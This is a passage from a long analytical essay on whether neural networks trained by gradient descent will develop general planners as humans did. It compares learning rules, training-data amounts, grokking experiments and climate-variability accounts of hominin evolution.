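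In predictive coding, each layer predicts a neighbouring layer's activity, and separate error neurons register the mismatch. Activity throughout the network shifts to reduce the mismatches. Each connection then changes in proportion to the error at one end times the activity at the other. *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) applies such a rule to networks that keep track of their position as they move. The networks developed units resembling grid cells, which are neurons in mammals that become active at points forming a hexagonal lattice across the ground. A network trained by backpropagation through time, which carries errors back through earlier moments as well as earlier layers, developed the same pattern. One mathematical reason is that, once activity has settled, the predictive coding rule approximates backpropagation through time with a memory of one step.

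In 2020, Lillicrap and colleagues conjectured that the brain represents errors as differences in activity. In their account, feedback nudges a neuron towards the activity that would have given a better answer. Each synapse onto that neuron then changes in proportion to the shift in the neuron's activity multiplied by the activity of the input neuron. No separate error signal is necessary, because the difference between two positive firing rates can be negative. *GAIT-prop* (2020) derives a rule of this kind that exactly matches the updates of backpropagation when the weight matrices are orthogonal. Such matrices preserve the lengths of activity patterns and the angles between them. The derivation uses a perfect inverse of the forward connections, which the paper acknowledges brains are unlikely to have.

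In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) think that the brain follows a principle other than backpropagation, which they call prospective configuration. The correct output is held in place, activity in the rest of the network settles into a pattern consistent with it, and the weights then change to make that pattern permanent. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the new activity follows.

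One example of the difference is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it has an injured ear, so it smells the salmon but hears nothing. Backpropagation weakens the path from sight towards hearing, part of which also leads to smell, so the bear's expectation of salmon weakens too. Under prospective configuration, the shared neurons first settle to a lower activity. This makes the predicted smell too weak, so the connections for smell strengthen in the same update to compensate.

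Song and colleagues also simulated an experiment in which people moved a stick towards a target while a force disturbed it. During training, the force went one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later, some trials combined the "blue" force with a red background. After such a trial, people changed how they moved on the next blue trial, even though the background had just been red. A small network with hidden units for the two contexts reproduced this change under prospective configuration but not under backpropagation. Prospective configuration reproduced it because the force reactivated the "blue" unit before any weights changed.

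This is good evidence against plain backpropagation in that small network. It is weaker evidence about networks in general, because the inference about context happens in the network's activity, and a large language model can also revise such an inference without changing its weights. Networks trained by prospective configuration did outperform those trained by backpropagation on several tasks, especially when the weights changed after every example, but letting the activity settle takes a lot of computation on ordinary computers.

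Three-factor rules adjust a synapse according to the product of the sending neuron's activity, the receiving neuron's activity and a signal from elsewhere. The usual candidate for the third factor is dopamine. Its release rises when a reward is better than expected and falls when it is worse, and it reaches many synapses at once. If a synapse keeps a brief trace of recent activity, the dopamine signal can determine whether that trace becomes a lasting change. This closely resembles reinforcement learning, but a single number shared across the whole network does not specify whether each neuron should have been more or less active.

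*Biologically inspired alternatives to backpropagation through time* (2019) describes e-prop, a learning rule that gives different neurons different learning signals. A network trained with e-prop solved a task that required storing a value and recalling it later, and on another task the variety of signals mattered. Replacing the synaptic part of the rule with one fitted to measurements of real synapses made little difference.

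These candidates overlap. Song and colleagues explain that if the weights in a predictive coding network change while its activity is still settling, the first changes match backpropagation and the later ones follow prospective configuration. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* presents a model of cortical circuits in which weak feedback produces learning like backpropagation, and strong feedback pushes neurons towards target activities.

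### Does the rule change what is learned?

Inferences from humans to networks depend mainly on whether a different learning rule leads to a different algorithm or only reaches the same one at another speed. The rule's biological realism hardly matters. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* proposes that the cortex may follow loss gradients that it computes by a mechanism other than backpropagation. It adds that the losses may differ between brain areas and over time, and that the hippocampus may learn in another way. If the brain does follow gradients, credit assignment gives little reason to doubt that networks will find the algorithms that people find.

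A neural network's loss surface has many low points, and Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that different training methods can settle in different ones and find different kinds of solutions. This affects Wentworth's argument for planners, which rests on compact policies taking up a larger share of the possible weight settings. If that share largely determines where training ends, most learning rules will find similar solutions. If the path taken during training determines it instead, the brain's learning rule may reach a planner that gradient descent can't, or the reverse.

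*The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) compares learning rules mathematically, in the limit of infinitely many units per layer. Gradient descent can adapt a network's internal features to the task. Under a Hebbian rule with only a global error signal, the features followed the statistics of the input instead. More training time would not remove this difference in what the network learns. If brains had only a broadcast reward, this would be a strong reason to treat them separately from networks trained by gradient descent. But brains may well have more specific signals, as most of the candidate rules assume.

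*Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020) found that classifiers could tell families of learning rules apart in simulation from summary statistics of the weights or activity. Recordings from several hundred neurons throughout learning might be enough to do this in an animal. Different rules therefore produce different patterns in weights or activity, although two networks could learn along different paths and still end up running the same algorithm.

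*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour. One, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a project in which people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained another network by gradient descent to draw the same skull. Each hidden unit's activity across all pixels is itself an image, so they could look at every step of both computations.

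The evolved network built the skull from reused components, and changing its weights varied meaningful features of the picture. The trained network drew the same picture from disconnected and overlapping pieces. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation and suspect that large models have it too. A planner represented this way would consist of several partial planners, perhaps one for travel and another for software, and an engineer who changed the goal of one would not change the others.

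The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule, because the evolved network also grew new units and nobody had set a skull as its target. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a single fixed target to produce fractured networks too, and they leave open whether gradient descent with a less specific objective could avoid them. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on training towards a single objective than on backpropagation itself.

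### One network under four rules

A cleaner design keeps the network and the data fixed and changes only the learning rule. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) trained the same image network with backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. On CIFAR-10, backpropagation reached 75 per cent accuracy, predictive coding and the spike-timing rule 57 per cent each, and feedback alignment 39 per cent. The final layers of the predictive coding and spike-timing networks still learned by backpropagation, so those two scores don't measure purely local learning.

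Leutenegger then compared each network with brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 photographs. For every pair of photographs, the method calculates how much the two patterns of activity differ, once in the network and once in a brain area, then checks whether the pairs rank similarly in both. It doesn't require matching units to brain cells. In V1, the first cortical area for vision, a network with random weights scored 0.053 and one trained by backpropagation scored 0.022, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This seemed to show that training makes networks less like the brain.

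The apparent advantage of untrained networks over trained ones in matching V1 has not held up. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) traces it largely to a response pattern common to all the photographs, which the analysis had left in the data. When Leutenegger used regression to predict brain activity from network activity, the trained network predicted it better, both in the original data and in all eight people in a second dataset. In *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026), local learning rules appeared to preserve more V1-like structure than backpropagation, but a correction attributes this to a software defect. With the defect fixed, predictive coding lost more similarity to V1 than backpropagation did. However, the predictive coding network's first layer had barely changed in training and its third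 had not changed at all, so that condition hardly tested predictive coding.

Leutenegger's most relevant test of the learning rule compared networks with a brain area that responds to objects. Networks trained by backpropagation, predictive coding or spike timing all resembled this area slightly more than the untrained network did, with no reliable difference between the rules. But the highest score was only 0.008, so the experiment can't rule out that the rules differ.

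### Where networks and brains converge

The best evidence of convergence comes from the earliest stage of vision. In 1996, Olshausen and Field trained a system without labels, solely to represent natural photographs with only a few units active at a time. Its units came to respond like simple cells in V1, each of which responds most strongly to an edge at a particular position and angle. Networks trained by backpropagation to classify photographs also commonly develop edge detectors in their first layer. The shared cause is that natural scenes are full of edges, and it has this effect under very different learning rules.

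Claims about language models rest on a looser comparison. Researchers record brain activity while people read or listen, give the same words to a model, and fit a linear formula that predicts the recordings from the model's internal activity. They then test the formula on new text. Its predictions are often well above chance, but a formula with thousands of inputs can succeed for many reasons. For example, the model's activity also reflects sentence length and word position, and a brain signal may vary with either even if the brain is doing nothing like the model's computation.

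Results with photographs call for caution, because in both of Leutenegger's datasets a baseline containing only the brightness and contrast of different parts of the image predicted V1 better than every network tested. In the similarity test, a single brightness value per photograph scored 0.054, as much as the untrained network. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compares models with a baseline that keeps only the neural activity common to all conditions of a task, and this baseline also scores high.

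Timing can inflate scores as well. Two of the people in Leutenegger's first dataset had seen the photographs in the same order. In the object area, their agreement was 0.062 over all pairs of photographs, but 0.023 without pairs from the same scanning run. This problem probably affects stories more, because neighbouring sentences share a topic as well as slow drifts in the signal. If researchers fit a formula to some sentences from a story and test it on others picked at random from the same story, some of its apparent success may come from similarities between neighbouring sentences.

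The broadest claim of convergence is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argue that as models become larger and more capable, even vision and language models increasingly represent the same things as similar, and that they are approaching a common statistical model of reality. Two of their reasons, the variety of tasks and a preference for simple solutions, also appear in Wentworth's case for planners. Kumar and colleagues say the paper contributes to an unproven optimism that better performance brings better internal structure, and they use their two skulls to show that it doesn't have to.

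Models that become more alike also don't have to end up like the human brain. In *Beneficial Misalignment*, Cheung (2026) expects similarity to people to be a useful sign of competence only up to about human level. His example is a move the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. There was about a one in 10,000 chance that a human player would have made the move, and it helped AlphaGo win the game. In the workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hold that language models already match people on many language tasks but differ significantly from brains in how they implement those abilities.

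### From similar representations to similar planners

Even if all the similarity scores were high and free of these problems, they would only measure how systems represent their inputs, and systems that represent a situation alike can do different things with it. For example, one taxi driver might work out each route from a map of the city, while another has memorised the route between every pair of popular addresses. A scan that compared their responses to street corners might find them nearly identical, because both need to know where they are, but only the first driver could work out how to reach a new address.

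The grid-cell networks are a real example of this. They learned only to keep track of their own position, and in doing so developed a code for position that closely resembles one in animals that navigate. A planner could use such a code, so its presence is a reason to think that networks can acquire one ingredient of planning from the same pressures as brains. Planning also requires a procedure that takes in a destination and returns a route, and the similarity of the codes is not evidence that the networks have one.

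For edge detectors, the probability of a shared cause and the probability that networks will have the feature are both high. Convergence in perception should not raise either probability much for general planning. The learning rule gives little reason to lower them, since nobody knows which rule the brain uses and several candidates approximate backpropagation. It mainly adds doubt about the form planning takes, because a rule that protects existing knowledge while correcting an error may build one planner for many goals where ordinary training builds several. To test this, researchers would have to change only a system's goal and check whether the same internal machinery produces the new plan.

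## How much data humans and language models learn from

A 20-year-old has heard and read perhaps 200 million words, and developers train the largest language models on over a hundred thousand times as many. This gap could weaken the comparison between people and networks even if both learn by following gradients. A learner with few examples has to get a lot out of each one, which favours methods that work in many situations, while one with trillions may do well by storing a separate answer for each kind of case. If people plan in a general way because they never had enough experience to do anything else, that reason doesn't apply to networks.

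### Counting words

Young children hear at most a few thousand words a day, according to Popescu-Belis (2026) in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*. At 5,000 a day, a child has heard about 9 million by age five. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a higher upper limit of 100 million words by age 12. That is about 23,000 a day, or 42 million by age five and 167 million by age 20. Reading for an hour a day from age 12 to 20, at 240 words a minute, adds another 42 million, for about 210 million in total.

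The companies behind the strongest models rarely disclose how much text they used. One of the largest published counts is the roughly 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or about 130,000 times the 20-year-old's total. It is 640,000 times the higher estimate for the five-year-old and 3 million times the lower one. The gap has grown quickly. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* gives 200 billion words for GPT-3 and 2 trillion for Llama 2, which are 2,000 and 20,000 times the 12-year-old's ceiling.

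### Counting what the eyes take in

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre carries one byte a second, the two eyes together send the brain 2 megabytes a second. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has publicised similar calculations, some with ten bytes a second per fibre, which would make the human totals ten times as large. The table uses one byte a second per fibre, 12 waking hours a day up to age five and 15 after that, and four bytes of text per token.

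| What is counted | Person aged 5 | Person aged 20 | Qwen3 | Qwen3 relative to the 20-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 42 million | 210 million | 27 trillion | 130,000 times as many |
| Bytes (from the eyes, or of text) | 160 terabytes | 750 terabytes | 144 terabytes | a fifth as many |

By this count, a five-year-old has already received slightly more data than the model. Hearing and touch would add to the child's total, though fewer nerve fibres carry them.

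A byte of visual data is less informative than a byte of text, because what someone sees at one moment is nearly the same as what they saw a moment before. Text is less repetitive, since people mostly write things down when they have something to say. People born blind also learn to talk, reason and plan, so visual data can't be what makes up for people learning from far fewer words than language models do.

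The relevant count depends on the ability. The number of words is a reasonable measure for grammar. For planning, the best measure would probably be how often the learner had to find a way to reach a goal and then saw whether it worked. Nobody has counted this for either people or models.

### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition since 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from a child-sized amount of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Entrants may use 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. The organisers supply a corpus, but entrants may use their own. The 100-million-word version includes 28 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's books, 22 million from film subtitles and 15 million from an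 encyclopedia in simple English. Since 2025, models on the leaderboard may train on at most ten times their track's word limit, counting repeats. The organisers consider hundreds of passes over the same text an implausible model of childhood, and the 2024 round showed that extra passes favoured teams with more computing power.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model scores a point when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The best entry of 2024, GPT-BERT, scored 86.1 per cent after training on 100 million words and 81.2 per cent after 10 million, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). In the first round, the best entries had beaten Llama 2 by a wide margin on island effects, which are limits on which parts of a sentence a question can ask about. Models can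 evidently learn most of the grammar in BLiMP without training on trillions of words.

Having less training data hurts other abilities more. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries were comparable to a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP, but fell short of both that model and people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. On a test of conversational norms, such as giving as much information as the listener needs, models trained on 100 million words did worse than children.

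The organisers also considered using plain prompts instead of the tests that require further training, but concluded that models trained on so little data don't develop robust in-context learning. They cite earlier work on induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. In-context learning depends on these heads, which form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The lower figure is about nine times what a 20-year-old has heard and read, and people can pick up new tasks from a few examples long before that age. Language models therefore seem to need more text than any person gets to develop an ability that people also have.

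The latest round is still under way, with a workshop due in Budapest at the end of October 2026. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading Strict-Small model as of 8 September, which an automated research system developed. The model averaged 42.25 across nine measures, two of which compare it with human reading behaviour and with the order in which children learn words. The ten models compared in the paper scored 67 to 73 per cent on BLiMP, less than GPT-BERT had before the cap on repeated passes. Scores remain higher with the larger allowance. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75 per cent as the best English BLiMP score in May.

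One test in this round is closer to planning, because it requires keeping track of how a situation changes. The model reads about objects being moved between boxes and has to identify what a box contains at the end. The ten models scored between 17 and 29 per cent. The 2025 version offered five possible answers, so guessing would have scored 20 per cent. These models barely keep track of the changes. Either ten million words are too few to learn this, or text is a poor way to learn it.

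Some of the progress depends on much larger models. Edman and Fraser's *Qwenfant* (2026) was in first place in the new multilingual track at the time of submission, with 52.4 points against 45.9 for the organisers' baseline. Most of the gain came from preparing the data. They had a language model shorten the English text by removing filler words and repetition, then translate it into Dutch and Chinese. The rules allow this, but that model had learned from far more text than a child ever hears. The result is therefore good evidence of what a small network can learn from well-chosen text, but weaker evidence of what it could learn from a child's surroundings.

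### Scarce data, abundant data and limited room

A learner with little data needs good assumptions about what it will encounter, and must reuse what it learns. Charpentier and colleagues describe a BabyLM entry that built in one such assumption by splitting words into meaningful parts, such as stems and endings, instead of frequent strings of letters. This improved its results by about 40 per cent on tracking objects and 20 per cent on basic knowledge of the world.

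Some linguists think that children's assumptions about language are innate and very strong. In *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues argue that children can build grammatical structures for which they have heard no relevant examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. They add that models learn "impossible" languages, such as English written backwards, as easily as real ones. But other researchers have found that models learn English better than impossible variants of it. Bolhuis and colleagues reply that the largest difference in that work came from randomly shuffled words, which aren't a language of any kind.

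The BabyLM results count against part of this argument, since models with around 120 million weights learned most of BLiMP's contrasts from 100 million words. They don't show that the models learned the way children do. If the linguists are right about impossible languages, networks start with weaker assumptions than children and use data to make up the difference. When people learn a general method because they have strong assumptions and little data, that method would then be a poor guide to what networks learn.

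Abundant data can also push a network towards general methods, because its weights can store only a limited amount of information. In 2025, Morris and colleagues measured this limit by training language models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. If the same figure holds for Llama 3.1 405B, which is far larger than any model they tested, its weights can hold about 1.5 trillion bits. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. English carries roughly one bit per character, or four per token, so the training text contained about 40 times as much information as the weights could store, and the model had to compress it.

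People may be under less of this pressure. Everything a 20-year-old has heard and read comes to about 1.3 billion bits, and a brain with 10^14 synapses would have ample room for it at one bit per thousand synapses. Counting sight reverses the comparison again, because 750 terabytes is 60 times what those synapses could hold at one bit each. (Human memory obviously doesn't work like a hard drive, and people forget most of what they hear.)

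A model could compress its training data without learning a planner, though. A capacity of 1.5 trillion bits has room for a huge number of narrow rules, each of which covers many sentences but isn't general enough to plan with.

### Does training favour compact programs?

Wentworth's argument that compact policies take up a larger share of the possible weight settings applies even when a network has more weights than it needs. Suppose that each weight can take 16 distinguishable values and that two policies perform equally well, but the more compact one needs ten fewer weights to have particular values. The compact policy then occupies about a trillion (16^10) times as many settings as the other, so a process that picked at random among successful settings would almost always find it. Wentworth considers this the main reason why such networks can generalise at all.

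Vendrov instead credits weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It favours networks with a small sum of squared weights, which aren't necessarily compact. For example, if a network computes (w₁ + w₂)x and should return 2x, the most compact solution sets one weight to 2 and the other to 0, giving a sum of squares of 4. Setting both weights to 1 gives a sum of 2, so weight decay favours the solution that uses more weights.

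His other objection concerns distillation, in which engineers train a small network to copy the outputs of a large one. He argued in 2022 that if training found compact policies, engineers should be able to distil GPT-3 into a network with 10 to 100 times fewer weights. In practice, he said, performance dropped dramatically when distillation reduced the number of weights by more than a factor of about two.

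Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, didn't see why a factor of ten should follow, since a solution already takes up an enormous share of the possible settings if half the directions in which the weights can move leave the loss unchanged. He also doubted that such free directions always correspond to weights that can be removed. In the small network above, for example, raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount changes nothing, so one of its two directions is free, but deleting either weight from the solution where both weights are 1 halves the output.

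This second reply is stronger against pruning, which deletes weights from an existing network, than against distillation, which trains a new network that could find the one-weight solution. But the distillation evidence is also out of date. In 2023, Meta reported that a Llama model with 13 billion weights outperformed the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Meta trained it on much more text and didn't distil it from GPT-3, so it isn't a compressed copy of the same policy. The result does show that most of GPT-3's weights weren't necessary for its level of performance.

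Bushnaq also suggested that small weights and short descriptions might be almost the same thing. The curvature of the loss around a low point determines how far the weights can move before performance suffers. By his calculations, this curvature depends on how many independent features the network computes and how large they are. Fewer and smaller features make a broader low point, which training is more likely to find. He expected weight decay to reduce the number of features by limiting how much information passes between parts of a network. But he had not formalised that step, and he wasn't sure that his measure matched Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

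Vendrov said that a rough equivalence would be a crux for him. Wentworth's post had already made him substantially more inclined to expect search in trained networks, mainly because relaxation can generate heuristics for many problems. The two measures could still differ, since a network with few features doesn't necessarily have a short program. Experiments on small networks show more clearly when training produces a general procedure rather than stored answers.

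### When memorisation gives way to a rule

In 2022, Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic in which the numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. One network trained on half the entries in a division table for 97 numbers. It answered those almost perfectly in under 1,000 training steps but still failed on the other half. After close to a million steps, it got the unseen half right as well. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

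The jump depends on how much of the table the network sees. In a related task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the network took longer to generalise when it saw less of the table. When it saw around 25 to 30 per cent, removing one percentage point of the table increased the typical time by 40 to 50 per cent. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums in clock arithmetic with 113 numbers, then worked out what it had learned. The network represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation. This general mechanism developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped suddenly when weight decay removed those memorised answers. Vendrov cited this work as a case of weight decay slowly selecting a general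 algorithm.

According to Varma and colleagues (2023), the amount of data matters because memorising requires larger weights with each new example, whereas a general procedure requires weights of about the same size however many examples it covers. Suppose that each stored answer adds one unit of weight and the procedure takes 2,000. Training that keeps weights small will then lead a network to memorise 1,000 answers but to compute 10,000. As this account predicts, networks that had already generalised went back to memorising when Varma and colleagues trained them further on a small enough part of the data.

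So more data can make a general solution more likely, although comparing children, who learn from little data, with networks, which learn from a lot, suggests the opposite. But a single exact rule covers every entry in these tables, and most text follows no such rule. For example, a network that has found a rule for addition still has to store the names of capital cities.

### Grokking in language models

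Morris and colleagues found a similar change in models trained on ordinary text. The models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more text, they stored less about each passage and predicted new text better. Li and colleagues (2025) looked for grokking in saved versions of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights, from a training run that went through most of its text only once. Performance on held-out tasks kept improving after the model had learned the corresponding training examples. This change came at different times for different kinds of material, so a large model doesn't switch from memory to rules all at once.

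Something similar may happen in models trained on about as many words as a child hears. Charpentier and colleagues tested BabyLM models on the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed" and compared their preferences with people's. Scores didn't change over the first 10 to 50 million words of training, then began to rise. The researchers cautiously suggest that the models had moved from memorising or overgeneralising to using a real rule.

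A model can also lose a general method while still performing well on familiar cases, so testing only those cases can miss the loss. In controlled tasks, Yang and colleagues found that after further training, a model could recover its performance on items it knew but still be unable to apply the same computation to new ones.

None of these experiments found a planner, but they make it more plausible that a network will learn a general procedure when one procedure covers many examples and is more efficient than storing the answers. People may have developed general procedures for a different reason, because they have little experience to learn from and strong inherited assumptions. In the earlier formula, the experiments raise p, the estimate that ignores the human case, and the difference in causes lowers c. Suppose p rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and c falls from 0.3 to 0.2, with q still at 0.7.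 The estimate for a general planner rises slightly, from 0.42 to 0.46, but the part that comes from the human case halves, from 0.12 to 0.06.

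## Changing environments and the variety of training data

The variety of training data may matter as much as its amount, since Wentworth's argument that a compact policy will be general depends on the problems being varied. Some researchers think that variety also shaped the human mind, because our ancestors' climate kept changing. If they are right, and varied training data puts similar pressure on networks, variety could help cause general planning in both.

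### Unstable climates and flexible hominins

Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line. *Environmental Context of Hominin Foot Evolution* points out that open, dry country may have spread millions of years after hominins first walked upright. That timing would conflict with the savannah hypothesis, which says that our ancestors began to walk upright as grassland replaced forest. Older accounts of hominin evolution often tied a trait to one new habitat in this way.

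In the 1990s, Richard Potts of the Smithsonian Institution proposed a different account, called variability selection. In the interview *Climate and human evolution*, he describes it as natural selection in response to a dramatic increase in environmental variability. Traits that help in many habitats outlast traits that suit only one, which stop being useful when that habitat disappears. Potts had complained in *Environmental Hypotheses of Hominin Evolution* that many scenarios rested on very little data about where hominins lived, and he later helped to collect such data.

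In *Increased ecological resource variability during a critical transition in hominin evolution*, Potts, Dommain and colleagues (2020) analysed a 139-metre sediment core from southern Kenya that covers about a million years. The core contains 30 ancient soils, which formed when the local lake dried out, and plant and algae remains that indicate how much fresh water, grass and tree cover there was. All three fluctuated more and more from about 400,000 years ago.

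The core comes from about 24 km south of Olorgesailie. Hominins at Olorgesailie made large hand axes for some 700,000 years, using stone they found within 5 km. By 320,000 years ago, the inhabitants were making smaller and more varied tools, using pigments, and obtaining volcanic glass from 25 to 95 km away. Around the same time, other species replaced about 85 per cent of the region's mammal species. Potts and colleagues add that recent hunter-gatherers also invest more in technology, travel farther and rely more on distant allies when their resources are unpredictable.

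The timing fits the hypothesis well, but erosion has removed the layers at Olorgesailie from between 500,000 and 320,000 years ago. The tools changed sometime in that period, so nobody can tell from this site whether they changed before or after resources became unstable.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Potts and Faith (2015), in *Alternating high and low climate variability*, placed hominin evolution in a longer sequence of stable and unstable periods, and Foerster, Asrat and colleagues (2022) also argue that climate variability influenced hominin evolution. But a study led by Andrew Cohen, who had also worked on the Kenyan core, found that variability and the turnover of species may not be closely related, according to Colorado State University's *Climatic variability might not drive evolutionary change as much as previously thought*. *Biomarker δ13C values record consistent savanna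 vegetation and variable alkalinity* reports that leaf waxes from a much earlier period at Olduvai in Tanzania suggest the mix of plants stayed the same for about 40,000 years while the climate alternated between wet and dry, so a changing climate doesn't always change the food supply.

There are also many rival explanations. The social brain hypothesis attributes large brains to the demands of living in groups, and other accounts point to cooking, hunting or the growing stock of cultural knowledge. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, write that the field has no widely accepted unifying explanation. They favour their own, in which hunters used up the largest prey and then needed better tools and more skill to catch smaller animals.

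Ben-Dor and Barkai's main objection to variability selection is that variability has no direction. Hominin brains roughly doubled in volume over two million years, with pauses, but the unstable periods Potts describes alternated with calm ones. An unstable climate should favour adaptability while it lasts, but something else, such as culture, would have to make the gains accumulate. Ben-Dor and Barkai don't dispute the climate record.

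This is a serious objection to variability selection as an explanation of brain size. It matters less here, because adaptability is what a general planner would provide. The fossil animals at Olorgesailie are a bigger problem. Many of the mammals that became more common there were smaller species that ate both grass and leaves and could go without drinking. They coped with instability by eating a broad diet, so variety can favour a generalist without producing a planner.

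### Why a lineage can die out despite a better average

*Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* describes how fluctuations over many millennia could select for resilience. Some forms evolve repeatedly but die out in hard times, so only those that can survive the worst periods persist. A small calculation shows why success in good times doesn't make up for dying out in hard times.

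Suppose wet and dry generations are equally common. A specialist population doubles in a wet generation and shrinks to 40% of its size in a dry one. A generalist population grows by 10% in a wet generation and stays the same size in a dry one.

| | Wet | Dry | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | 1,000 animals after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.89 | 107 |
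| Generalist | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2,594 |

The specialist has the higher arithmetic mean, but population growth multiplies across generations. One wet and one dry generation, in either order, multiply the specialist's population by 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8. The square root of this product, the geometric mean, gives the typical growth per generation. After 100 generations, the specialist is extinct and the generalist has more than 100,000 animals.

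The result depends on the whole population facing the same conditions at once. If half of each generation lived in a wet valley and half in a dry one, and their offspring spread out again over both, the specialist population would multiply by 1.2 every generation. After 20 generations, a thousand specialists would become about 38,000, and a thousand generalists would become about 2,650. Variation between places can therefore favour a specialist even when the same amount of variation over time would drive it extinct.

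Ruthenis's point about fatal failure, in his comment under Wentworth's post, follows the same logic. If one growth factor is zero, the whole product is zero, however large the others are. He describes a stronger version of this pressure, which favours agents that can thrive in entirely unfamiliar environments, and suspects that this is how human intelligence arose. He also thinks AI developers already do something similar when they avoid repeating training examples.

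### Adding logarithms and averaging rewards

Multiplying growth factors is equivalent to adding their logarithms, and pretraining also adds logarithms. The loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The total loss over a text is therefore minus the logarithm of the product of those probabilities.

Suppose one model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.8 in English text and 0.01 in French, and another gives it 0.3 in both. With equal amounts of each language, the first model has the higher average probability, 0.405 against 0.3. But its average loss is 2.41 (using natural logarithms), twice the second model's 1.20. Pretraining minimizes average loss, so it favors the generalist, as a fluctuating climate does, and it does so even if every batch of training text mixes the two languages.

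Reinforcement learning usually maximises expected reward, which is an arithmetic mean. If the growth factors in the table were rewards for two kinds of task, training would favour the specialist, with a mean of 1.2 against 1.05. A network that fails a task gets a low reward and goes on to the next one, whereas a lineage that dies out cannot recover. Within a long task, however, the probabilities of success at each step multiply. An agent that has to complete 20 steps, and gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, finishes only 36 per cent of its attempts. Training on long tasks therefore penalises an agent that cannot handle one unfamiliar situation, but it may still produce an agent that fails at a rare kind of task if this improves results on common ones.

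A model in pretraining can also hedge in a way that a foraging animal can't. If two continuations seem equally likely, the model can give each a probability of 0.5, and its loss will be 0.69 whichever one comes. It can thus avoid a very large loss on an unfamiliar case by being less confident, without learning to handle the case. An animal that can't tell whether the rains will fail has to stay by the lake or leave. (A population can hedge to some extent, as plants do when their seeds sprout in different years.) Learning to predict better would still lower the model's loss, so varied data still favors general methods, but the pressure is weaker than the threat of extinction.

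### Variety in text and in tasks

Internet text covers far more subjects than any hominin encountered, but predicting the next token is the same task throughout, and the mix of text stays broadly similar during a stage of training. Ruthenis mentions that developers avoid repeating examples, but most new examples are similar in kind to those the network has already seen. People face a different kind of novelty when their crops fail and they have to find another way to feed their families.

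Reinforcement learning tasks are closer to Benito's jobs, because their goals vary and the network has to act to achieve them. But they tend to come from fields where a program can check the outcome, such as mathematics and coding. A thousand coding problems may therefore differ less than Benito's dozen jobs in the ways that matter for learning to plan.

Changing environments and changing goals are also different kinds of variety. An animal in an unstable climate still needs food and water, but has to find new ways to get them. A retargetable planner has to accept new goals even when the environment stays the same. The two overlap when a change in the environment creates a new subgoal, such as finding another lake during a drought, and Wentworth's argument from recursion applies to these cases. But if hominins mainly had to find new ways to achieve the same goals, their history is less direct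 evidence about training on many goals.

### How many tasks a network needs

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how much variety a small transformer needs in its training tasks before it learns a general method. Each task had a list of eight numbers hidden from the network. The network saw up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and an output, and had to predict the outputs. An output was the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its hidden number, plus random noise.

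A network can do this by storing the hidden lists from training and finding which of them best fit the examples, or by using ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates the numbers directly and so works for lists that weren't in training. The researchers varied the number of different lists in training while keeping the total number of training sequences at 128 million.

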